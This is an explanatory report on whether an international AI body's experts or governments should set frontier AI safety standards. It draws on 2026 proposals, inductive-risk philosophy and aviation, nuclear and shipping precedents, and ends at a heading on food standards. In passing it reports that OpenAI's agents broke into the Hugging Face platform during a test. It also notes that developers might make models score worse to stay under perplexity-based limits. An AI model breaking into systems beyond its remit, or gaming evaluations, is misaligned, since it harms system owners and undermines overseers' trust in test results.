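# The authority of an international AI body's technical staff over safety standards

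## The proposed international AI body and the question of who sets its standards

Since 2023, companies, governments and researchers have proposed an international body that would write safety standards for the most capable AI systems and check whether developers follow them. A common model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites and publishes nuclear safety standards. No international AI body with binding powers exists. Whoever drafts a charter for one will have to decide whether its experts may change a safety limit they find to be wrong or must ask governments first.

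If the body's technical experts have to wait for a vote before changing a standard, a limit they know to be unsafe can stay in force for months while developers build up to it. Letting the experts act alone means that unelected officials can hold up a project worth billions, or one that a government regards as vital to its defence.

### Models, compute and the two halves of an international body

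A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Developers train it by running vast amounts of text and other data through a program that adjusts its own internal numbers until its output improves. Training requires compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres. Engineers measure it in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, and the largest training runs use more than 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros). More compute has tended to produce more capable models, so FLOP can serve as an early but rather crude sign that a model deserves attention.

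A safety standard specifies what a developer must measure, what result makes safeguards compulsory, and what those safeguards are. A hypothetical standard might require anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to test whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon, and to restrict access to it if it can. The FLOP figure determines who has to test. The test result at which the restriction becomes compulsory is a capability threshold, a measured level of what the system can do. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute turned out to reach the same dangerous level, the standard would not cover it, and someone would have to lower the FLOP figure.

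International organisations usually have a technical staff and a political organ, either of which could set standards. The technical staff, also called the secretariat, are the organisation's employees. They work under a director-general and draft standards, take measurements and carry out inspections. The political organ is the council or conference where heads of state or government, or more often their delegates, vote. Many organisations also consult panels of expert advisers who hold no post. Staff *recommend* a standard if it has no force until the political organ adopts it, and *decide* a standard if it has force without a prior vote.

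The difference is less clear in practice than on paper, so political economists separate formal authority (the legal right to decide) from real authority (effective control over the outcome). Ministers who cannot interpret a test report will often approve whatever the staff put before them, so even the right to recommend can give staff considerable influence. Regulators also distinguish risk assessment (estimating how likely and how bad a harm is) from risk management (choosing what to do about it). In the invented case, finding that the smaller model is dangerous is risk assessment. Lowering the limit is at least partly risk management, because it brings more companies under the duty and costs them money.

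### From OpenAI's 2023 proposal to the September call

The idea of an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) became widely discussed in May 2023, when three leaders of OpenAI published a post on the governance of superintelligence. They wanted any project above a certain level of capability or compute to answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits and test compliance with safety standards. They left open who would write those standards. In February 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argued for a similar watchdog alongside a joint research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory.

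OpenAI addressed the subject again in June 2026 with a more demanding proposal. According to Gizmodo, its chief executive Sam Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for an international organisation that could help the world take coordinated action, up to and including slowing frontier development. A week earlier, its rival Anthropic had said that a slowdown would probably be good if the world could manage one. The power to slow development goes well beyond the power to write test procedures, because someone must judge when to use it and the losses fall on particular companies and countries.

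Governments took up the idea of an international AI body on 21 September 2026, when Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland. The signatories want companies to test models before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to "explore creating" an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". A News reported that Støre compared this institution to the IAEA. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, endorsed the request the same day in nearly identical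 words, which Asianet Newsable reproduced in *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed at the launch, including those of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, South Africa and Kenya. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories, the Hindustan Times noted in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). Most frontier developers are based in the United States and China. By late November, 32 states and the Commission had signed, according to Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, quoted in Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

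The request for an institution is one sentence long and mentions no secretariat, council or voting rule. The last function it lists, having states meet when a model crosses a threshold, hints at a division of labour. The staff would presumably establish that a model had crossed the threshold, and the states would then choose the response. But the signatories did not settle who sets the threshold. Staff who set it as well as measuring models against it would control when leaders have to meet, rather than just applying a standard that governments had set. The Hindustan Times pointed out that governments still have to negotiate the thresholds.

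Two days after the launch, the heads of the two best-known AI companies spoke at the UN Security Council. Altman asked for common international standards, including standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, as Xinhua reported in *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with systems for evaluation and verification. He also wanted common standards for testing models and an international channel for reporting serious incidents, according to the Hürriyet Daily News article *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). Much of what the two men asked for involves measurement, where expert staff have the most obvious advantage. Altman added that labs in San Francisco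 cannot make the most important decisions alone and that accountable governments should help shape them. Governments could help shape a standard without voting on every revision.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, opposed a global regulatory body at the same meeting and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices, Hürriyet Daily News reported. President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States would not take part in a "globalist scheme" to control the technology, according to *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), carried by the Global Times. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms. As long as the United States holds to its position, a charter that lets staff bind American developers has little chance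 of being adopted. Drafters who want the United States to join will probably have to offer it a veto or a body that only advises.

### The companies' own standards body

Some of the developers are meanwhile preparing a substitute for an international body. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to create a private Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to a report by The Information. Stan (2026) relayed the report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, but her outlet had not verified it. The companies hope to open the authority by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers remain undefined.

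According to Stan, the companies first wanted federal oversight but dropped the idea when a draft executive order failed to find enough support inside the Trump administration. Their model is FINRA, the organisation through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The comparison makes the plan look somewhat better than it is, because FINRA works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which must approve most changes to its rules, whereas no government would oversee the AI companies' authority. Its experts could perhaps correct a wrong limit within days, but they would be employees of a body founded by the companies it regulates. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, said in September that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

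### Paris and Bridgetown

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, gathered leaders and executives on 9 November 2026, mostly by video, and produced a text that is more specific about who sets standards than the September call. The version published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine states and nine companies as signatories, including Britain, Japan, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Two weeks later Macron spoke of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

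The signatories of the Paris declaration commit themselves to safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", which leaves binding rules to national regulators. Policy makers, researchers and developers would build a common evaluation framework, with shared technical standards that keep pace with the models. An existing network of government testing institutes would help make results comparable. The declaration does not specify how the three groups would resolve a disagreement. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it contains no shared risk limits. The lack of shared limits restricts the technical staff's authority, because international experts cannot correct a common limit that states have not agreed on.

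At the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres called for talks on a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. He wants member states to develop it within a year and to put independent, credible oversight in place, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He wants the framework to include common approaches to testing, "clear safeguards and standards", and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). These sound like the tasks of an agency, but Gill had described something looser before the summit. According to Head Topics, he said the framework offers countries a structure for building their own safety infrastructure and is neither a treaty nor a regulation. Guterres leaves office at the end of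 December, so his successor will have to find out which description member states will accept.

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, would not let an international office decide whether her country should cut off access to a company's AI models in an emergency. Asked whether her government should have a "kill switch" for this purpose, she agreed and wanted to make it a condition of sale, allAfrica reported. Small states that host no frontier developer have little influence over how models are developed. A right to cut off access at home would give them some protection even if the international standard were wrong and nobody had yet corrected it.

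### What the existing bodies may do

The United Nations already has a purely advisory expert body on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve from February 2026 to February 2029 and issue an annual report synthesising existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. They also publish shorter thematic briefs. One, released on the day of the September call, dealt with AI safety and the loss of human control, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). The panel could report that a safety limit was wrong, but it would have no authority to change it. The General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue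 attached to it a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and other interested parties. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that the first session, in Geneva in July 2026, drew more than 4,000 participants and representatives of 170 countries, and that the second will follow in New York in 2027. Guterres counted 111 participating countries that had never before joined any discussion on AI. Participation is broad, but the forum meets once a year and its function is discussion.

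China has sponsored the only new intergovernmental organisation in the field, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Mchunu's post *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified the agreement in November and cites a Foreign Ministry spokesman who put the number of founding members at 38, but it is a weak source for both the ratification and the membership figure.

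According to the official summary in EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO aims to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary does not mention any power to issue standards that bind members. The Foreign Ministry's stated priorities are practical cooperation and capacity building in the Global South. Supercar Blondie, in *World AI Cooperation Organization has been formed with 29 countries*, expected the organisation to help countries develop common approaches to safety and technical standards, which would only be coordination. The outlet lists Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa as members, and all three also signed the September call, so support for the two projects overlaps. If both projects eventually publish standards, a developer could face two different limits, and neither staff could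 correct the other's.

### From advice to final decision

Of the 2026 calls for an international AI body, only the Paris declaration assigns the power to set standards, which it gives to national authorities. The possible arrangements form a scale, differing in what the staff may do when they find a limit wrong and in which rule applies by default if the political organ does not act.

| Arrangement | What the staff may do | When the corrected limit binds | If governments do nothing |
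|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | Publish the finding | When a national government puts it into its own rules | The old limit stays |
| Adoption by vote | Recommend a new limit | After the political organ adopts it | The old limit stays |
| Provisional decision | Issue a new limit for a fixed time | At once | The new limit lapses and the old one returns |
| Decision with override | Issue a new limit | At once | The new limit stands |
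| Final decision | Issue a new limit | At once | The new limit stands, and only a change to the treaty can undo it |

A charter can give the power to override a staff decision to the political organ as a whole or to a single member with a veto. This choice matters as much as whether the organ adopts limits by vote or can only override them. Governments that disagree tend to do nothing. If the organ must vote to adopt a new limit, deadlock preserves the old one, even if every expert considers it unsafe. If the organ can only override the staff by majority, deadlock leaves the staff's correction in force. If one powerful member can cancel a limit alone, the staff will rarely issue one without consulting that member first.

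The UN panel belongs in the first row. Civil aviation and nuclear safety standards broadly fit the second, while two draft treaties on advanced AI let staff act first and give governments a way to overturn their decisions. The institution in the September call could take any of the five forms. A charter can also use different forms for different parts of a standard. In the invented case, staff might correct the weapons test on their own authority, while the political organ keeps its vote on how dangerous a result must be before the lock becomes compulsory.

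## Which parts of a safety standard are technical

A charter can divide a safety standard between staff and governments only if its drafters know what a standard consists of. Cyberattacks are a useful subject for working this out, because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well models carry them out and publishes the results. One of its tests is a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A model has to complete a 32-step attack on it, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. A newer version of the same model finished in 6 of 10, a result published in May in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

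Suppose an international body turned this test into a standard. It would need six parts, filled in here with invented values. (Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.)

| Part | Content in the invented standard |
|---|---|
| Hazard | Attackers without expert skills take over company networks |
| Test | Ten attempts at the 32-step attack, with up to 100 million tokens each |
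| Number at which a duty begins | More than 5 completed attacks in 10 |
| Safeguard required | Sale only to vetted customers, with monitoring of their use |
| Level of risk accepted | At most one extra major attack a year |
| Consequence of a breach | A fine and withdrawal of the model |

### What evidence can settle

Whether attackers could use a model in this way is a question of fact, which tests and incident reports help to answer. Deciding which harms deserve a standard requires a judgement about priorities. The first edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review that governments commissioned in 2023, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects as well as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) confined the second edition to the frontier risks. They consulted widely and gave sensible reasons for dropping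 the other subjects, but the decision did not follow from any measurement.

The test is the part of a safety standard where experts have the clearest advantage. They can find out whether repeated runs agree and whether the task resembles a real attack. Interpreting the results also takes skill. AISI's simulated network has no active defenders and does not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so AISI would not say whether Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended system. In April the model also failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which centres on industrial control systems. But it got stuck in the ordinary IT sections, so AISI could conclude little about its skill with industrial equipment. A minister who knew only that the model had failed might well have concluded that it lacked this skill. The newer version completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

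Even the test involves choices that can't be made from data alone. AISI gave the model up to 100 million tokens per attempt and found that performance was still improving at that limit. A higher limit would probably have produced more than three successes. The right limit depends on whether the standard should protect companies from petty criminals or from a foreign intelligence service, which can pay for far more attempts.

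The threshold at which a duty begins depends on both facts and preferences. Engineers might estimate how many more attacks would follow if a developer released a model that succeeds half the time instead of a third. They cannot turn this estimate into a threshold until someone tells them how many attacks are too many.

Testers can check a safeguard by trying to break it, although the result may not hold for long. After OpenAI's agents broke into the Hugging Face platform during a test between May and July 2026, the UN's scientific panel questioned whether today's safeguards will work once agents can understand and plan around them, according to Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026). Two safeguards that work equally well can burden different people. Vetting customers shuts out small firms that cannot afford the paperwork, while monitoring every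 user reduces everyone's privacy.

The level of risk to accept is the least technical part of a safety standard. Experts can compare one extra attack a year with the number that companies already suffer, or with the benefits of a cheaper model. They have no special insight into whether the benefits are worth the extra attacks, particularly if one country gets the benefits and another suffers the attacks. Deciding what should happen when a developer breaches the standard is similar. Economists can estimate what size of fine would deter a developer, but that estimate does not settle whether to withdraw a model that hospitals already rely on.

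### Risk assessment, risk management and the leak between them

*Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, a 1983 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, set out the classic form of the distinction between risk assessment and risk management. It divided assessment into four steps: identifying a hazard, relating the dose to the harm, estimating how many people are exposed and summing up the risk. In risk management, agencies then weigh that result against costs, law and politics. The committee wanted agencies to keep the two conceptually distinct so that nobody would bend the science to suit a decision, but it did not want to move them into separate organisations. International food standards follow a similar split.

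Under this scheme, the test and most of the work on the hazard belong to assessment. The accepted risk, the consequence and the choice among effective safeguards belong to management. The number falls between the two. The *International AI Safety Report* stays on the assessment side. Its writers had full discretion over the content and made no policy recommendations. The report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those that wait may leave society exposed. It leaves policymakers to resolve this dilemma.

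The philosopher Richard Rudner attacked this kind of division thirty years before the committee drew it. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), he pointed out that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand far more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake inductive risk.

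Heather Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, found the same problem at a much earlier stage of research. In one of her cases, pathologists studying dioxin examined the same slides of rat liver and disagreed about which showed tumours. A pathologist who is unsure about a slide still has to classify it. If pathologists habitually call doubtful slides harmless, dioxin looks safer in every later calculation, and a government that receives only the final figure cannot see how those classifications affected it.

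Several AI companies made a judgement of this kind in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that these companies tested new models, could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, and added safeguards before release. They treated doubt as a reason for caution. Under a rule that required proof of danger, the companies could have released the models without the extra safeguards on the same evidence.

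### Ten attempts and two kinds of error

The invented network-attack standard shows how large inductive risk can be. Suppose governments have agreed that a model is too dangerous for general sale if its true success rate is above 50%. Nobody can observe that rate, so the staff count successes in 10 attempts and clear the model if there are at most 5.

A model with a true success rate of 60% ought to fail this test, but luck will sometimes hold it to five successes or fewer. If the attempts are independent of each other, the chance of this is the sum of the binomial probabilities for zero to five successes:

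P(X ≤ 5) = Σ (from k = 0 to 5) C(10, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(10−k) ≈ 0.37

Here X is the number of successes, and C(10, k) is the number of ways to place k successes among ten attempts. The staff would clear this dangerous model about 37% of the time. They would also wrongly fail a model with a true rate of 40% about 17% of the time, because it would succeed six or more times in that share of tests. The staff can change both error rates by moving the cut-off or running more attempts.

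| Rule for clearing a model | Dangerous model (60%) cleared | Acceptable model (40%) held back |
|---|---|---|
| At most 5 of 10 | 37% | 17% |
| At most 3 of 10 | 5% | 62% |
| At most 25 of 50 | 10% | 6% |
| At most 50 of 100 | 3% | 2% |

A cut-off of 3 in 10 stops nearly all of the dangerous models but also holds back most of the acceptable ones. Extra attempts reduce both errors, but they take time and computing power. A hundred attempts at 100 million tokens each could use ten billion tokens. Extra attempts also help little when a model's true rate is close to the limit. A model with a true rate of 51% would still pass the hundred-attempt test about 46% of the time.

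Luck could have affected AISI's actual results just as much. Under the rule of 5 in 10, the staff would have cleared the April version of Mythos Preview and held back the newer one. Yet the April version's three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still get at least six of their nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely, and a careful staff would take that into account.

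The two errors hurt different people. If the staff wrongly clear a model, the victims are likely to be organisations with weak defences, many of them in countries with no AI industry. If they wrongly hold one back, the developer loses sales and its home government may lose an advantage. Defenders also lose out, because a model that can find a way into a network can help the network's owner fix the weakness. A statistician can calculate every row of the table, but choosing a row means deciding how much loss to one group is acceptable to prevent loss to another.

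### Can the staff just report probabilities?

Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide how to act, instead of accepting or rejecting it themselves. He also argued that the same hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and an error would be more serious in some than in others, so no single standard of proof would suit them all.

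His proposal works rather neatly for the network attack. Let p be the probability that a model's true success rate is above 50%. Let C be the cost of wrongly clearing a model and H the cost of wrongly holding one back. The expected cost of clearing it is pC, and that of holding it back is (1 − p)H. Holding it back is therefore the better choice when

p > H / (C + H)

If the staff start by assuming all success rates are equally likely, three successes in ten give a p of about 11%, and six in ten give about 73%. Governments that consider a wrongful clearance nine times as bad as a wrongful hold should stop any model with a p above 10%, including the April version of Mythos Preview. If they consider it only four times as bad, the limit rises to 20% and the April version goes on sale, even though the staff report the same 11%.

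Rudner had anticipated this answer. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 11% has accepted the hypothesis that 11% is the right figure, so the same problem arises for that hypothesis. Jeffrey's defenders reply that people can hold a degree of confidence without accepting any further claim about it. Douglas's objection is harder to answer. The 11% depends on the token budget, the missing defenders and the assumption that all success rates were equally likely to begin with. Publishing p for several budgets and starting assumptions would help, but the staff cannot do this for every small decision made while building the test.

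Isaac Levi argued in *Must the Scientist Make Value Judgments?* (1960) that scientists commit themselves to their profession's standards of proof, so they need not weigh the social consequences of each error. This defence protects an individual employee from the charge of acting politically, but it does not help the body as a whole. Someone still has to choose the body's standards of proof, and researchers did not develop the conventions of academic science with cyberattacks in mind.

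Jeffrey's answer is still the most useful for someone drafting a charter, even if it does not make the choice purely technical. Governments could state in advance how much worse one error is than the other. The staff could then work out the number of attempts and the cut-off for each new test without consulting governments again.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 22 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity as a single number on which the whole industry could base its limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token in a text that it did not see in training, and a lower score is better. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, called the log-perplexity,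 is about 0.77. Raising e to that power gives a perplexity of about 2.15, so the model was about as uncertain as someone guessing between two equally likely tokens.

The log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since dropped below 0.8. Pachocki connects the latest drop with powerful new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

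In a related statement, OpenAI called for evolving limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people, and for developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold. The company conceded that interpreting shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment". It said that society must answer the question of how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. This is close to the division between assessment and management, since experts would do the measuring and the public would set the limit. OpenAI did not say which institution would answer for society.

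Perplexity is an attractive measure partly because developers can calculate it early, before they spend months refining a model. An employee of METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, considered it a much better basis for limits than compute, because developers keep finding ways to get more from the same computing power. thezvi quotes this view in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and broadly supports publishing the scores. Microsoft has already reported a score of 0.819 for one of its models on OpenAI's test data.

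The most serious weakness is that perplexity measures only the first stage of training. Thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they are almost three years apart. In between, OpenAI taught its models to reason step by step, which greatly increased what they could do. A limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress. In the passage quoted by Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki himself acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning does not lower perplexity despite "a drastic increase in capabilities".

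Comparing companies is also difficult. OpenAI calculates its scores on a snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Microsoft could compare its model directly because it had access to that data and divides text into tokens in the same way. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called the access a special case and suggested measuring bits per byte, which would remove the effect of different tokens. Companies would still need a common text that none of them had trained on. Unlike an ordinary benchmark, a limit like this one would also reward poor scores, so companies might find ways to make their models look worse than they are, for example by leaving code out of the first stage of training and adding it later.

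Even a comparable score would not identify a hazard. A model that completes six network attacks in ten can plainly help an attacker, but it is not obvious what a model with a log-perplexity of 0.76 can do. Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects more to emerge between 0.68 and 0.7 but does not know what they will be, and OpenAI may not be testing for them. Equal steps on the scale may not bring equal gains in ability either. Pachocki expects small improvements to matter more as models approach the unknown point at which the remaining text is unpredictable.

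The proposal is also unfinished. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit or date. Reuters found that he had not specified what milestone would allow developers to go further, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). For now, the staff could use perplexity roughly as FLOP figures are used, to decide which models to test first. Perplexity alone cannot settle where a limit should be, because a rule against going below 0.7 would be a decision about how much unknown danger to accept, even though it looks like a measurement.

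### Where the staff have the strongest case

The staff have the strongest case for deciding how to design the test, how to fix its faults, and whether a particular model has exceeded the threshold. Mistakes in this work are mostly factual, so other experts can detect them by repeating it. The staff should publish the choices that affect the result, such as the token budget, because governments will otherwise approve a level of caution without knowing what it is.

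The technical staff have a strong case for setting the cut-off only if governments have already decided how much risk to accept and how much worse one of the two errors is than the other. If the staff then found that tests had missed half of a model's successes because the token budget was too small, they could lower the cut-off to keep the risk at the level governments had chosen. Without those decisions from governments, the staff would be setting the level of risk themselves.

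The staff should also decide whether a safeguard works, because testing can answer that. If several safeguards work, the staff should recommend one and explain who would pay for it. They should also make a recommendation when a new hazard might be added to the standard, because adding one extends developers' duties into a new field. Governments should decide how much risk to accept and what happens after a breach, because they have to answer to the people who bear the losses. Governments should also decide on any limit on perplexity until someone can connect a score to a particular harm.

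## Staff recommend and governments adopt

Most international safety standards began as expert recommendations and took effect after governments adopted them. Aviation, nuclear power, shipping and food all use some version of this procedure, but they differ in where a proposal can fail and how long it takes, from a few weeks to more than a decade. Suppose the staff of the invented AI body find that the network-attack standard lets too many dangerous models pass, and want to lower the cut-off from five successes in ten to three. What happens next depends on which of these systems the charter's drafters copied.

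### Civil aviation

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states and more than 12,000 standards and procedures, on subjects from pilot licences to air traffic control. The experts with the most influence over these standards sit on the 19-member Air Navigation Commission and are not ICAO employees. Governments nominate them, and the ICAO Council, a political organ of 36 states, appoints them for three years. According to ICAO's *Air Navigation Commission* page, they act independently and do not represent the country that nominated them. The United States, China and Russia each currently have a nominee on the commission. In an AI body built like this, experts picked by governments would have the power to recommend standards, while the body's own staff prepared the papers.

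ICAO describes the route of a proposal roughly as follows.

| Step | Who may change the text | Who may stop it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A panel of specialists drafts the standard | The panel | The Commission | About two years, up to and including the Council's vote |
| The Commission reviews the draft and asks states for comments | The Commission | The Commission | Part of the two years |
| The Council votes | The Council | 13 of its 36 members, because adoption needs two-thirds | Part of the two years |
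| Member states may disapprove | Nobody | A majority, which means 97 states | Three months |
| Each state may notify a difference | Each state, for itself only | Nobody | Until one month before the standard applies |

ICAO estimates that it usually takes two years to get from first proposal to adoption. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* puts the date of application about eight months after that, for a total of about two years and eight months. On that schedule, if the AI staff proposed their new cut-off in December 2026, developers would not have to meet it until August 2029. By comparison, AISI's count of successful attacks doubled between two versions of one model in about a month.

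The old standard stays in place unless the Council votes to adopt a new one. After that vote, the new standard stands unless 97 governments object within three months, which has not happened in more than 70 years. Careful drafting is probably part of the reason, but it is also hard to organise 97 objections when a government that dislikes a standard has an easier way to avoid it.

A state can opt out of a standard more easily through Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that founded ICAO. If the state cannot comply with the standard, or considers a different rule necessary, it must notify ICAO of the difference and may then keep its own rule. ICAO (2024) therefore told member states in a letter that its standards have "a conditional binding force". Over the high seas, where no country's own rules apply, aircraft must follow ICAO's rules of the air and states cannot notify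 a difference.

ICAO can also move much faster than its usual timetable. On 22 February 2016 the Council banned lithium-ion batteries as cargo on passenger aircraft, and the ban applied from 1 April, less than six weeks later. It helped that the ban belonged in a manual of technical instructions. ICAO explained in a 2022 paper that the treaty annex on dangerous goods contains only high-level, stable requirements, while the manual holds the details. Even so, the Council made the decision, not the staff. The World Health Organization's director-general can declare a health emergency without a vote, but ICAO's staff have no equivalent power.

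### Nuclear safety

At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the split between general rules and detailed instructions also determines who decides. According to the IAEA's description of its safety standards, Safety Fundamentals state principles, Safety Requirements set out what operators and regulators must do, and Safety Guides recommend ways to comply. Five expert committees review each draft, member states comment on it, and a Commission on Safety Standards endorses it, according to the IAEA's *Safe use of nuclear technology*. Fundamentals and Requirements then need the approval of the 35-member Board of Governors. Guides do not go to the Board, and the agency issues them on the authority of its director-general.

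An AI body with the same arrangement could have a requirement to test models for their ability to attack networks and to restrict those that do too well. A guide would set the token budget, the number of attempts and the cut-off. The staff could then lower the cut-off from five to three without a vote of the political organ. Governments would still know about the change in advance, because the AI body would probably want member-state officials on its committees, as the IAEA has.

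This is the closest any of the four systems comes to letting staff make the technical choices while governments keep the political ones. But a board that votes only on general language may not notice when it has let whoever writes the guide decide how much risk is acceptable.

IAEA standards also have less legal force than the word "requirement" suggests. A poster by Colgan, Delattre and Pinak quotes the agency's statute, under which the standards apply to the IAEA's own operations and to a state's activities when that state requests it. The standards become compulsory for a power station when a national regulator writes them into its rules.

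The Board's part of the system is slow. In June 2016 it approved a new requirement on management systems to replace one from 2006. This was the last of seven general requirements to be updated in a revision that began in 2008, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights senior management's role in maintaining safety*. The full set of fourteen was not complete until 2019, the IAEA reported. Even after the Fukushima meltdowns in March 2011, the Board did not approve the resulting changes to five requirements until March 2015. Nuclear regulators can tolerate a four-year wait more easily than an AI body could, because reactors run for decades on designs that change little.

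### Shipping

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) once struggled to update its ship safety rules because changes needed governments' active consent. Under the 1960 version of SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, two-thirds of the parties had to accept an amendment before it entered into force. Governments seldom objected strongly, but many never sent in their acceptance. The organisation adopted six sets of amendments between 1966 and 1973, and none entered into force.

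The 1974 version of the treaty reversed the rule for its technical chapters, using a procedure called tacit acceptance. Specialists from member states work out an amendment in a sub-committee, and the Maritime Safety Committee can still change it. Adoption requires a two-thirds majority of the treaty parties present and voting. The amendment then counts as accepted on a fixed date unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties whose fleets make up at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. That date is normally two years after adoption and never less than one. The amendment enters into force six months after acceptance.

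The process can be quick by the standards of treaty law. After the attacks of September 2001, governments adopted a security code for ships and ports in December 2002, and it was in force by July 2004. The AI staff's new cut-off would take at least 18 months to enter into force after adoption. Here too, a state can opt out of the amendment by objecting in time.

The tonnage rule gives more influence to the countries where owners register their ships. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have more than 40% of the world fleet, so they would need only a few allies to stop an amendment. Counting objections to an AI standard by computing power would give one or two countries a similar veto.

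Tacit acceptance applies only after governments have adopted a proposal. In October 2025 IMO members met to vote on a charge for ships' greenhouse gas emissions, which they had approved in principle that April. The United States threatened supporters with visa restrictions and port fees. Members voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, so the period for objections never began.

### Food and the ractopamine vote

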